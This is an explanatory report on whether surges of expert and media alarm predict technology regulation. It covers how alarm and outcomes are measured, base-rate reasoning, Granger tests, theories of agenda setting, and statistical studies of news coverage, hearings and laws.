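# Does expert and media alarm predict the regulation of new technologies?

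## What counts as alarm, as regulation and as a successful prediction

Scientists, officials or newspapers often become suddenly worried about a new technology, as they did about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, genetically modified crops in the 1990s and artificial intelligence from 2023. Sometimes governments respond with new rules. Political scientists study part of this as agenda setting, or how some issues and not others get the attention of the press and government. A forecaster asks the narrower question of how likely regulation is when alarm about a technology has just risen, what kind it would be and how soon it would come.

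Three cases from medical research show why it is hard to define alarm, regulation and a successful prediction. They come from *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by AI Impacts, a research group that looks to older technologies for lessons about AI. In 1964 the public learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent, and congressional hearings and lawsuits followed. In 1972 the public learned that researchers in Alabama had for decades withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act. The suspicion that the virus behind COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan led to some attempts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but to no significant change of policy. The Wuhan entry dates from December 2023 and, like any finding that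 no regulation followed, could still change.

People who say that alarm "leads to" regulation may mean that alarm usually came before regulation, that regulation is more likely after alarm than without it, or that alarm causes regulation. The first claim can be true when the second is false, and the second can be true when the third is false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Measuring alarm

In this report, alarm means a measurable rise in expressed concern about a technology. Experts and officials express elite alarm, and the press expresses media alarm. The two overlap a good deal because reporters get much of their material from officials. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) suggest in *A Failure to Communicate* that policymakers in a well-known set of Washington interviews may have given newspapers so little credit for shaping their priorities because these policymakers were as likely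 to be the source of a story as its target. A forecaster who sees both kinds of alarm rise together may therefore be counting the same concern twice.

The easiest way to measure media alarm is to count articles. A researcher picks search words, runs them through a newspaper archive and plots the results by month. The count depends heavily on the words chosen. A search for "drone" misses articles about "unmanned aircraft" and includes articles about male bees. *Automated Text Classification of News Articles*, a guide by Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues, covers the decisions that researchers make before they measure anything, and describes them as consequential. Counts also rise when newspapers publish more articles overall.

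Measuring a topic's share of front-page stories avoids that last problem. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) tracked the monthly share of each policy topic across 31,034 front-page stories published in the New York Times from 1996 to 2006. Human coders had assigned each story one topic. Shares suit the study of politics, since legislators have limited attention too. But a technology's share falls when a hurricane dominates the front page, even if nobody has become less worried about the technology. The study's 19 topics cover all of public policy, so they would be too broad to isolate most single technologies. Researchers also use front-page shares to define a media storm, a sudden, large and lasting surge of news on one topic. The usual test is a rise of at least 150% in a week, to at least 20% of front-page stories,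 for at least a week, though Walgrave and colleagues concede that these thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary".

Neither counts nor shares measure tone, so a wave of admiring articles looks the same as a wave of worried ones. Much of the software for scoring tone uses word lists, subtracting the number of negative words in a text from the number of positive ones. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores of five ready-made tools with those of human coders on Dutch economic news. The tools agreed little with one another, and the study judged them mostly unreliable for research, at least on that material. Cruder methods are even less reliable. If a researcher just counts the word "recession", an article announcing that the recession is over is recorded as bad news. Economic news should be an easy case, since almost everyone agrees that unemployment is bad.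 Coverage of technology is harder to score, because a headline such as "Scientists fear new rules will strangle gene research" counts as negative even though it expresses fear of regulation, not of the technology.

Open letters and expert surveys come closer to measuring elite alarm. A letter is easy to record because it has a date, a text and a list of names. But only people who agree with it sign it, and experts who aren't alarmed seldom write letters to say so. A survey can reach those experts, if they answer. However, researchers often don't run the first survey until the worry has started, so they have no earlier figure to show whether alarm has risen.

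Mentions in legislatures are hard to classify, because a hearing is both a sign that legislators are worried and something they do about it. Speeches, questions and newly introduced bills are best counted as alarm, and formal hearings as an outcome, so that the same hearing isn't used to predict itself.

### The outcome ladder

"Regulation" can mean anything from an advisory leaflet to a ban, and much of the disagreement about whether alarm leads to regulation comes from people having different ends of that range in mind. The outcome ladder splits official responses into five levels.

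| Level | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing or inquiry | Officials formally take evidence | US congressional hearings after the cancer-cell injections of 1964 |
| Non-binding guidelines | An official body gives advice without penalties | The Belmont Report of 1978, on the ethics of research on human subjects |
| Binding agency rule | A regulator uses powers it already has | The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rule for small commercial drones |
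| Statute | A legislature passes a law | The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers |
| Ban or moratorium | A government stops an activity, for good or for a time | Italy's closure of its nuclear power plants after Chernobyl and a referendum |

The ladder includes only measures that restrict a technology or put duties on the people who make or use it, so a law that subsidizes a technology doesn't count, however much alarm came before it. Governments also skip levels and take them out of order. The National Research Act, for instance, led to the Belmont Report, so the statute came before the guidelines.

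### When the clock starts

The lag is the time from the start of a surge of alarm to a stated level on the ladder. The surge starts in the month when the chosen measure first rises clearly above its earlier level. If a surge begins in March, a committee holds a hearing in June, and a statute passes two years after the hearing, the lag is 3 months to the hearing and 27 months to the statute. Each level reached gets its own lag, because a single "time to regulation" could mean either figure. Each government also needs its own record, since the same accident can lead to a ban in one country and a committee in another.

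Rules that were already under way before the surge do not count as predicted by it. For example, the alarm over the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, cannot have predicted changes that came before it. AI Impacts notes that US safety regulation was already tightening by then, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dated from 1975, and that utilities had already canceled many planned plants. This strict exclusion will sometimes be unfair, because a surge may get a bill passed after years in committee. Counting such bills would be worse, since it would credit alarm with laws that were coming anyway.

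Any table of lags has two further problems. First, one law can follow several alarms. AI Impacts lists the National Research Act as the result of both the Alabama syphilis study and a scandal the year before, in which researchers at the Willowbrook school in New York had deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis. The lag is two years from the Alabama scandal and three from Willowbrook, and entering both as successes counts one law twice. Second, an alarm that has produced no law has no lag, so an average over the alarms that did produce laws will understate the wait for people whose alarm has not yet led to one.

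### Why a high hit rate can mislead

Suppose someone tracks a set of technologies and records, for each one in each year, whether a surge of alarm began and whether a statute followed within two years. Each record is a topic-year. The table shows 100 topic-years with invented figures.

| | Statute within two years | No statute within two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge of alarm | 8 | 32 | 40 |
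| No surge | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is how often a given kind of regulation occurs in a period, with or without alarm. In the table it is 10 in 100, or 10%. The hit rate is the share of regulations that came after an alarm, which is 8 of 10, or 80%. The predictive value is the share of alarms followed by regulation within the stated time, which is 8 of 40, or 20%.

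Someone who looks back from the ten statutes sees alarm before nearly all of them and concludes that alarm is a strong signal. Someone standing in the middle of a surge faces four chances in five that no statute will come in time. Both have read the table correctly, but only the second has the number that a forecaster needs. The two numbers are connected by Bayes' theorem:

predictive value = hit rate × base rate ÷ share of topic-years with alarm

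With the figures above, the predictive value is 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%. Much of the reason it is so low is that surges are common. If newspapers raised alarm more readily, so that surges occurred in 80 topic-years instead of 40, the hit rate could stay at 80% while the predictive value fell to 10%. That equals the base rate, so alarm would not help predict a statute, even though it came before eight in ten of them.

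In the original table, a statute follows 20% of the topic-years with a surge in alarm and about 3% of those without one (2 of 60). A statute is therefore six times as likely after a surge, even though most surges are not followed by one. The predictive value also changes with the level on the ladder. If hearings followed 30 of the 100 topic-years, and alarm again preceded 80% of them, the predictive value for a hearing would be 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 60%.

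Filling in the bottom row and the right-hand column requires records of years without alarm and of alarms that regulation did not follow. Lists of famous cases rarely include these. Their compilers chose cases because regulation followed or the alarm became famous. This is called selection on the outcome, and it distorts any rate computed from the lists.

For a technology that has gone some time without a law, forecasters often prefer the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant, a 20% chance over two years corresponds to about 10.6% a year (1 − √0.8). The rate may well change over time, since alarm fades.

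To be checkable, a forecast must specify the level of regulation, the government and the deadline. A forecast of "regulation" alone can hardly fail, because some official somewhere will eventually issue something. Even with a specific forecast, one case is weak evidence, since a forecaster who gives a law a 20% chance should see no law four times out of five. Predictions are successful if, over many cases, about a fifth of such 20% forecasts come true, and if forecasts that take alarm into account are more accurate than those based on the base rate alone.

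### Predicting is not causing

Researchers who have monthly figures for both news and official action often use a test named after the economist Clive Granger. They first predict this month's hearings on a topic from the hearings of earlier months. Then they add earlier news coverage and predict again. In its simplest form the second step is an equation:

hearings this month = a + b × hearings last month + c × news last month + error

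If c differs from zero by more than chance would explain, past news improves the prediction, and news is said to "Granger-cause" hearings. In *Which Came First?*, Bellemare quotes a light-hearted use of the method. To find out whether the chicken or the egg came first, two agricultural economists regressed eggs on past eggs and past chickens, and then chickens on past chickens and past eggs.

The word "cause" in "Granger causality" has misled many people. In Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, the economist Kevin Hoover explains that the concept "concerns predictability and not control". His example is a 1972 finding that the money supply Granger-causes national income, which did not show that the Federal Reserve could steer the economy by changing the money supply. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) write in *Clive William John Granger* that adding further variables can reverse a conclusion about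 what Granger-causes what. They add that Granger meant his test to forecast data the model had not seen, and was disappointed that researchers mainly applied it to the data they had used to fit their models. The test on unseen data is the one that matters for foreseeing regulation.

An accident is the variable most likely to be missing from an analysis of alarm and regulation. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. The spill was a focusing event, a sudden, visible accident or revelation that draws attention to a risk. It filled the news, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The headlines were a good reason to think a new law more likely. But the spill both produced the headlines and gave Congress a reason to act, so the headlines may not have contributed to the law. To find out whether they did, one would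 need to know what Congress would have done after the same spill with less coverage.

News coverage may well have had some effect. Wolfe and colleagues describe how coverage of the spill gave environmental and fishing advocates an opening to promote their own account of the problem and their own solutions. Walgrave and colleagues do not claim an autonomous media effect, and they treat news as one source of information about events.

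Alarm can help a forecaster predict regulation without causing it, but the prediction may fail when alarm arises in a new way. Suppose that past headlines predicted laws because accidents led to both. Headlines prompted by an open letter, with no accident behind them, may not predict laws as well. Whether alarm causes regulation matters even more to a campaigner or company that hopes to change the law by generating headlines.

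Influence also runs from government to the press. Newspapers may cover a bill because it is about to pass, in which case the coverage predicts the law without causing it. Walgrave and colleagues checked for a similar problem with congressional hearings and found that newspapers almost never announce planned ones, which makes it less likely that the hearings explain the earlier news. Over longer periods, government and the press can influence each other. Wolfe and colleagues describe American crime policy this way. Violent crime rose from the late 1960s, and coverage, public concern and congressional attention rose with it. They argue that coverage became a cause of policy as it fed back into public and official attention, although the press neither constructed the crime wave nor caused the shift in the policy agenda. When influence runs both ways, there is no single answer to which came first,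 and a Granger test may well show that each predicts the other. Walgrave and colleagues found this for front pages and hearings, with the stronger result running from news to Congress.

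## Theories of how public attention becomes law, and why it often does not

Researchers have proposed several theories of why some surges of alarm lead to new laws and others do not. Most concern public policy in general, though a few deal specifically with technology. The theories rarely include probabilities, but each implies something about how likely regulation is after an alarm and how long it takes.

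### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention seldom stays on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem remains unsolved. He described five stages. In the first, some experts worry about a problem but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, causes alarm, along with confidence that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers cause smog, for example, but don't want to give up their cars. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and usually another issue is starting to cause alarm. In the last, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and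 programs that government created at the height of the alarm almost always survive.

Regulation should therefore be most likely while alarm is high and the costs are still unclear. If that chance passes, the next may not come until interest revives. But *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs doesn't make clear whether people discover the costs before or after government acts. The order matters a good deal to a forecaster, because alarm will often produce nothing if people discover the costs first, but will often produce laws, including some they regret, if they discover them afterward.

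Peters and Hogwood tested the theory using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. They compared the timing of these changes with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, in the following decade in four, and before public concern in one, welfare. The match was weaker for entirely new organizations, whose numbers peaked in the same decade as concern in five areas, later in four and earlier in three. Where they could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which fits Downs's claim that a problem never quite returns to obscurity. Decades are a crude measure, though, because a peak in concern in 1961 and an agency founded in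 1969 would count as simultaneous.

Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't exciting in themselves. A technology with many satisfied users and few victims fits this description fairly well. Downs also thought that conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than after, as with poverty and malnutrition. But people may become alarmed about a new technology before it has harmed anyone.

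### Policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why issues get onto the government's agenda when they do. In his account, three things develop largely independently. People come to see something as a problem, specialists work out possible solutions, and the political situation changes, for instance through an election. A policy window opens when all three come together. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a crisis or accident can open a window, and so can lobbyists, analysts and other "policy entrepreneurs" who look for chances to get an issue onto the agenda.

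Policy windows close quickly. Kingdon gave several reasons, including that officials may believe they have dealt with the problem, or that the event that opened the window has passed. Advocates therefore need a proposal ready before the alarm starts, because attention may move elsewhere before anyone can write one. Kingdon compared missing a policy window to missing a launch window in spaceflight, after which the mission has to wait for the next suitable alignment.

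On this theory, the same amount of alarm can lead to a law in one case and to nothing in another. Suppose a workable bill is ready in half of all alarms, political leaders are willing to act in half, and the two are independent. Then a quarter of alarms have both, and in those cases a law should come fairly soon. In the rest, the wait has no obvious limit. The theory is easy to apply circularly, because once a law has passed, people can simply conclude that the window must have been open. A fair test would record whether a bill and political support existed before anyone knew the outcome.

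### Punctuated equilibrium

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that many policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. They attributed it partly to institutional friction, the effort needed to get a decision through a political system, and partly to cascades, in which people pay attention to something because others do.

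Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, note that a proposal becomes harder to advance at each stage. Getting a hearing on a bill is easier than getting a vote, and passing it in one house of Congress is easier than enacting it. Their example is Social Security, the US public pension system. After a reform in 1939, two presidents called for further change, advisory commissions supported it, and members of Congress introduced many bills, including 54 in 1941 alone. Congress made only two very minor adjustments before 1950, when it raised benefits by 77% and greatly extended coverage in a single law.

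Friction delays change, but it also makes the eventual change larger. If pressure for reform grows by one unit a year, and a legislature acts only when the pressure reaches ten, the law will stay the same for nine years and then change by ten times as much as it would in a yearly adjustment.

Since researchers can't observe friction directly, they look for signs of it in the sizes of policy changes. Jones and Baumgartner's draft chapter *Policy Punctuations* starts from a simple model:

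policy this year = policy last year + adjustment

If each yearly change is the sum of many small, independent influences, the changes will form a bell curve. Changes in US federal budgets include too many tiny and huge changes, and too few in between, to fit one. This pattern is measured by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance, which equals 3 for a bell curve. Jones and colleagues examined 15 sets of data, including budgets, statutes, hearings and news coverage, and all had the tall peak and heavy tails that go with higher kurtosis. The pattern was stronger in institutions with more friction, meaning those where decisions were harder to reach. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that friction increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States,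 Belgium and Denmark.

After an alarm, a forecaster should expect hearings to be common and statutes rare but large. The statistics don't show that alarm sets off the large changes. Jones and Baumgartner found no simple link between the biggest budget changes and outside events, and they consider predicting particular policy responses "probably a fool's errand". Wolfe and colleagues cite Wolfe's own finding that news coverage affected how quickly a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it did.

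Cascades may sometimes create enough pressure to overcome friction. A reporter covers an issue because rival reporters are covering it, a senator calls a hearing because of the coverage, and the hearing produces more stories. Attention can grow very quickly this way, even when the underlying problem has changed little. But Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that the pressure may also be short-lived, like a fad. Divisions within government also limit this pressure, since Democrats and Republicans in Congress organize separately and may respond to different signals.

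### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how alarm about a risk can reinforce itself. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic, and a striking event provides an example. People who know little about the risk take their neighbors' worry as evidence, while some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each public expression of worry makes the danger easier to recall, so more people believe in it, and politicians come under pressure to act. Kuran and Sunstein call those who start this process deliberately "availability entrepreneurs", who may be activists, companies or officials.

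Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident, read frightening stories about the waste in the local newspaper and began to organize protests. By August the state's health commissioner had declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, had promised to relocate 239 families. President Carter had also declared an emergency. Within days scientists began to signal that people were exaggerating the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarm risked fierce criticism. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

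The statute followed the news by about two years. But the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting a law before the story broke, so under a strict count the alarm would not count as a predictor of the law. Kuran and Sunstein nevertheless think the publicity was crucial to its passage. Public concern also lasted longer than Downs's theory would suggest. In a 1987 study by the agency, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems.

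Kuran and Sunstein chose Love Canal and two other scares as examples of costly mistakes. Because they selected these cases by outcome, the cases can't show how often a cascade leads to a law. Their theory does imply that vivid stories and organized campaigns should predict regulation better than expert estimates of the danger do. They accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they don't claim that alarm is usually wrong.

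### Collingridge's dilemma and the case for moratoria

The British historian of science David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to design good rules, and that by the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it and resist control. If so, early alarms should lead to inquiries and guidelines more often than to binding rules, and later alarms should meet stronger opposition despite having better evidence.

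*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, draws on some forty years of experience and finds the dilemma real but often less severe than Collingridge suggested. One reason is that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, may emit pollutants that chemists already understand and regulators know how to limit. Even then, advocates of control often lose at first and win later, as the technology spreads and the means of control improve. Nuclear power and aviation posed less familiar dangers, but technically competent organizations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Control has been harder where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology has broad and poorly defined uses.

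Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that temporary moratoria could help keep a policy window open. When a technology is new, few organized interests defend it, and many kinds of regulation are politically possible. But a US agency that wants to make a rule must respond to public comments, weigh costs against benefits and be ready to defend its decision in court. It often lacks the facts to do this, so it waits. Meanwhile, the industry grows and people get used to the product. By the time the agency has its evidence, the industry may be strong enough to block the rule. Wansley would let agencies halt or limit the use of a technology while they ran experiments on its risks. The agencies would then have to start making a rule or lift the moratorium.

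The public could still lose interest in the meantime, but the moratorium would help by keeping a large industry from forming before the agency was ready to act.

A moratorium would be hard to get. It is at the top of the outcome ladder, and the full scheme would require a new statute, which Wansley thought Congress was very unlikely to pass. A moratorium could also do harm. If e-cigarettes help smokers quit, for instance, keeping them off the market would lead to more deaths. Wansley based his argument mainly on the histories of e-cigarettes and fracking, and conceded that he couldn't prove it in the abstract. He also didn't think the scheme suited every risk. Experiments may be impossible or unethical when the danger is catastrophic, and if harms take decades to appear, a moratorium long enough to study them would last too long to count as temporary.

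### Technology panics

Other writers think that alarm about technology usually calls for patience. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Grady and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describe a "tech panic cycle". In their account, only inventors and specialists know much about a new technology at first. Critics warn of imaginary harms without any real misuse to point to, and the public can't judge the warnings. Threatened industries join in, journalists find that frightening stories attract readers, and politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft bills. Then people try the technology, find it useful and see that the worst predictions haven't come true. The fear subsides, and the critics move on to the next invention.

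One of their examples is recorded music. In the 1920s newspapers reported that jazz caused suicide and murder, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed it for tooth decay. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians banned its members from recording because it saw records as a threat to their jobs. But the political pressure was on the technology's opponents. A poll found that 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the union, and after a Senate hearing the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties.

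*Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) makes a similar case about the internet. Thierer defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology or medium, especially one that young people use. He stresses that people profit from exaggerating threats. When parents became afraid of predators on social networks, for example, some companies that sold age-verification technology tried to persuade lawmakers to make it compulsory. Thierer prefers education and gradual adaptation to regulation, arguing that people learn to cope with a technology by using it and that early restrictions limit this learning. He accepts that some panics change the law while others are forgotten, and quotes the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who observed this in the 1970s.

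Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, restates the argument in legal terms. He thinks general laws on fraud, injury and contracts already cover most of the harm a new technology can do, and that judges can apply them case by case. Legislators who write special rules have to guess how the technology will develop, and large companies often shape those rules to their own advantage. He therefore thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". Dickinson shares Grady and Castro's dislike of hasty regulation but disagrees with them about how often it happens. They believe policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict printed books, records and films, while he sees a recurring sequence of wonder, fear and legislation. Both accounts rely on well-known panics, so neither can show how often alarm leads to regulation.

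But some alarms were justified, and governments acted on them too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. It also cites estimates that respiratory illness from US coal-fired power generation killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls tightened. Earlier controls would presumably have saved many more lives. Regulating late is tolerable only if the damage is gradual and reversible.

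Fear may also fade because precautions have reduced the danger, as they have in aviation, so its fading does not show that it was groundless. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), a press release about Grady and Castro's work, urges policymakers to delay laws on generative AI until the last stage of the cycle. By then the technology is in ordinary use, which is when Collingridge thought control would be hardest. Only a count of late and false warnings could show which are more common.

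### The predictions compared

The table shows what each theory implies for a forecaster. Most entries are inferences, because the theories seldom include a probability or a lag.

| Theory | Chance of regulation after alarm | Lag | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Highest at the peak of alarm, lower once the costs are clear | Short, or else until interest revives | Governments act no more often around peaks of concern than at other times |
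| Policy windows | High only with a ready proposal and political support | Short if both exist, otherwise open-ended | Alarms with both lead to laws no more often than other alarms |
| Punctuated equilibrium | High for hearings, low for statutes unless a cascade overcomes friction | Long and irregular for statutes | Statutes follow alarm as often and as quickly as hearings do |
| Availability cascades | High for vivid risks with organized campaigners | Short, about two years for Love Canal | Expert estimates of danger predict laws better than publicity does |
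| Collingridge's dilemma | Low for binding rules, at first for lack of knowledge and later because of opposition | Long, often until harm is widespread | Governments regularly adopt effective binding rules before harms are clear |
| Tech panic cycle | Low, because fear fades as people adapt | Usually no law before the fear fades | Fear stays high after most people have adopted the technology, or laws usually follow the peak |
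| Wonder, fear, legislation | High | Not specified, but after fear has set in | Most alarms end without legislation |

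## Statistical studies of news coverage and legislative action

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by comparing counts of news stories with records of what Congress did afterward. They have found fairly good evidence that more coverage leads to more hearings. There is less evidence about statutes, and some of it suggests that coverage slows their passage. Most of these studies concern American politics in general, so a forecaster has to judge how well their results apply to a new technology.

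### Hearings

Walgrave and colleagues compared their sample of New York Times front pages with records of 15,435 congressional hearings from the same period, 1996 to 2006. They left out defense, foreign trade and international affairs, because earlier research had found that the press and Congress affect each other differently on foreign issues. That left 16 domestic topics. For each topic and month, they used the topic's average share of the front page over the previous three months to predict its share of hearings. The delay makes sense because a committee usually needs a few weeks to arrange a hearing. Their basic model, simplified, is:

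share of hearings = topic's usual level + 0.436 × share of front page in the last three months + other terms

The other terms control for earlier hearings on the topic, public concern, media storms and how far a few subjects dominated the news. In the model, when a topic's share of the front page was one percentage point higher, its share of hearings was on average 0.436 points higher the next month. The Times printed about 235 front-page stories and Congress held about 117 hearings each month in this period, so roughly seven extra stories over three months were associated with half an extra hearing the following month.

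Walgrave and colleagues then tested whether news coverage is more strongly linked to congressional hearings during a media storm, using 61 storms about events in the United States. Without a storm, an extra point of front-page coverage was associated with 0.26 extra points of hearings. Each of the previous three months that contained a storm added another 0.13, so two such months doubled the association. This fits the theory that Congress ignores weak signals because of institutional friction and then overreacts to strong ones.

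The evidence on storms is weaker than the evidence on coverage in general. When Walgrave and colleagues analyzed periods with and without storms separately, the effect of coverage was 0.68 with storms and 0.20 without, but this difference was only marginally significant. In the combined model, each storm month also lowers a topic's predicted share of hearings by 2.4 points. The model's coefficients imply that a storm brings more hearings than the same amount of coverage without a storm only if the topic averages more than about 18% of the front page over three months. Topics averaged about 3%, and few worries about a single technology are likely to reach 18% for that long.

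The share of Americans who named a topic in Gallup's poll on the country's most important problem had no detectable effect on hearings a month later. Its coefficient was smaller than its standard error. Hardly anyone named some of the 16 topics, but leaving those topics out didn't change the result. Peters and Hogwood found a loose connection between the same kind of poll and government reorganization, but they compared whole decades. Over a few months, a forecaster who already knows how much coverage a topic is getting may learn little about hearings from this poll.

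The effect of coverage on hearings is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is of little use for predicting a given topic's hearings in a given month. The model explains only 4% of the variation over time in a topic's share of hearings, or 5% when it includes the extra effect of storms (a within-topic R-squared of 0.042 or 0.052). It explains around 74% of the variation between topics, but this mostly reflects the difference between topics that usually get many hearings and those that usually get few, which a forecaster would already know.

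An effect can be statistically significant and still be of little use for forecasting a single month. A significance test checks whether the average effect differs from zero, and with 1,920 observations even a modest effect can pass easily. Hearings in any one month also depend on everything else that affects them, from the interests of committee chairs to the congressional calendar. With an R-squared of 0.052, the model's typical error is less than 3% smaller than the error from guessing the topic's usual share every month (1 − √0.948 ≈ 0.026). The improvement would probably be even smaller on new data, because this figure comes from the data used to fit the model.

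Hearings are also much easier to get than laws, since a member of Congress who wants one needs to persuade only a committee chair. Walgrave and colleagues think Congress would probably have held no hearings on Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whose family fought in court over the removal of her feeding tube, without the media storm about her case. The storm is much weaker evidence of whether Congress would change the law for other patients. The researchers also recorded only the topic of each hearing, so a hearing at which senators demand lighter rules counts the same as one at which they demand a ban.

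### Laws

Two papers by computer scientists at North Carolina State University come closest to testing whether news predicts laws about particular technologies. The first, *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (Sheshadri, Hang and Singh, 2018), uses nearly 100,000 articles on about fifty subjects, mainly from the New York Times and the Guardian. For each subject and year, the researchers counted the articles and measured how similar they were to one another. They used software to represent each article as a list of numbers, so that articles with similar content got similar lists, and then averaged the similarity of every pair.

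The researchers found that when the number of articles rose, the articles covered a narrower range of stories, because a single event often causes both the extra coverage and the similarity. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, for example, 93% of the articles on surveillance that they studied from one year were mainly about him. They called a time when both volume and similarity were high a "prenatal period" because they thought a law might be about to be born. The definition doesn't include tone, so the surge of attention in a prenatal period only sometimes reflects alarm.

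They then looked at federal laws from the 101st Congress onward and reported that a prenatal period had preceded about 42% of them. This hit rate is not the chance that a law will follow a prenatal period, which also depends on how common prenatal periods and laws are. The paper gives neither figure. If 42% of all the years studied were prenatal, the periods would not help predict laws. If only 14% were, a law would be three times as likely after a prenatal period as in general, but with a base rate of 5%, its chance would still be only 15%.

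The paper also does not explain how the researchers matched each law to a subject, or how soon after a prenatal period a law had to pass to count. Their news data began in 1991, but the 101st Congress met in 1989 and 1990, so none of the coverage in the data could have come before that Congress's laws. The researchers also reported Granger tests with a median score of 5.63, above the 4.45 needed for significance. That suggests past news improved the fit in many subjects, but the figures were yearly and covered less than three decades, and the paper reports no forecasts of laws outside the data used in the tests.

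The second paper, *Framing Matters* (Sheshadri, Hang and Singh, 2018), does try to predict whether a given year will bring legislative activity on a subject. Its model measures how much the number of articles, their average tone and their similarity changed from the year before. It compares the pattern of these changes with the patterns in years with and without legislative activity, then combines the resulting probabilities and labels the year as active if the combined figure passes a threshold. The researchers tested the model on data they had not used to fit it.

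The results look impressive. The model got 13 of 14 years right for surveillance and made no errors on children's privacy. For a set of stories about a Facebook data leak it got five of seven right. For drones, the researchers report an F-measure of 0.875 on eight yearly labels. An F-measure runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases:

F = 2 × active years correctly predicted ÷ (2 × active years correctly predicted + errors)

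No combination of correct predictions and errors over eight years gives exactly 0.875 with this formula. The figure is probably the share of labels that were right, since seven out of eight is 0.875. With only eight labels, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 47% to nearly 100%, so the method could be right only half the time in the long run.

Predicting no legislative activity every year would have been almost as accurate as the model. According to the paper, American drone legislation began in 2015. If the eight labels cover 2009 to 2016, as seems likely, that prediction would have been right six times, compared with seven for the model.

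The definition of activity also makes prediction easier. A year can count as active if Congress only debated a law, so a correct prediction may not mean that a law passed. The researchers also use yearly news totals, which may include articles reporting that a law has passed. Those articles can't help predict whether it will pass. Drone coverage, for example, peaked in 2015, the same year in which the researchers date the first legislation.

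Because the model uses only the size of a change in coverage, it also cannot distinguish a sharp fall in the number of articles from a sharp rise. Its success would therefore not show that rising alarm predicts laws. The manuscript is marked as a draft, and the researchers may well have meant to correct some of these problems.

### Checking the dates

A model that predicts laws is limited by the accuracy of its dates for those laws, so the table compares the dates in the two papers with the legislative record.

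| Subject | What the papers record | Legislative record |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | First American legislation in 2015 | Congress had already included drone provisions in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 |
| Children's privacy | A law introduced in April 1998, with amendments from 1999 to 2005 and from 2012 to 2013 | Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule under it in 1999 and amended the rule in December 2012 |
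| Data breaches | The Personal Data Protection and Breach Accountability Act, supposedly in force from 2013 | A senator introduced this bill in February 2014, and it never became law |
| Surveillance | The USA Freedom Act, introduced in 2013 and passed in 2015 | These dates are correct |

The error about drones matters because the model was trained on so few years of data. If 2012 was an active year, coverage peaked three years after the first federal statute, and at least one of the labels used to score the model may be wrong.

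Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "prenatal" period before the children's privacy law, in which the number of articles doubled between 1995 and 1999. But the law passed in 1998, so some of that coverage appeared afterward. A regulator made many of the later "amendments" using powers Congress had already given it, so they belong on a different level of the outcome ladder.

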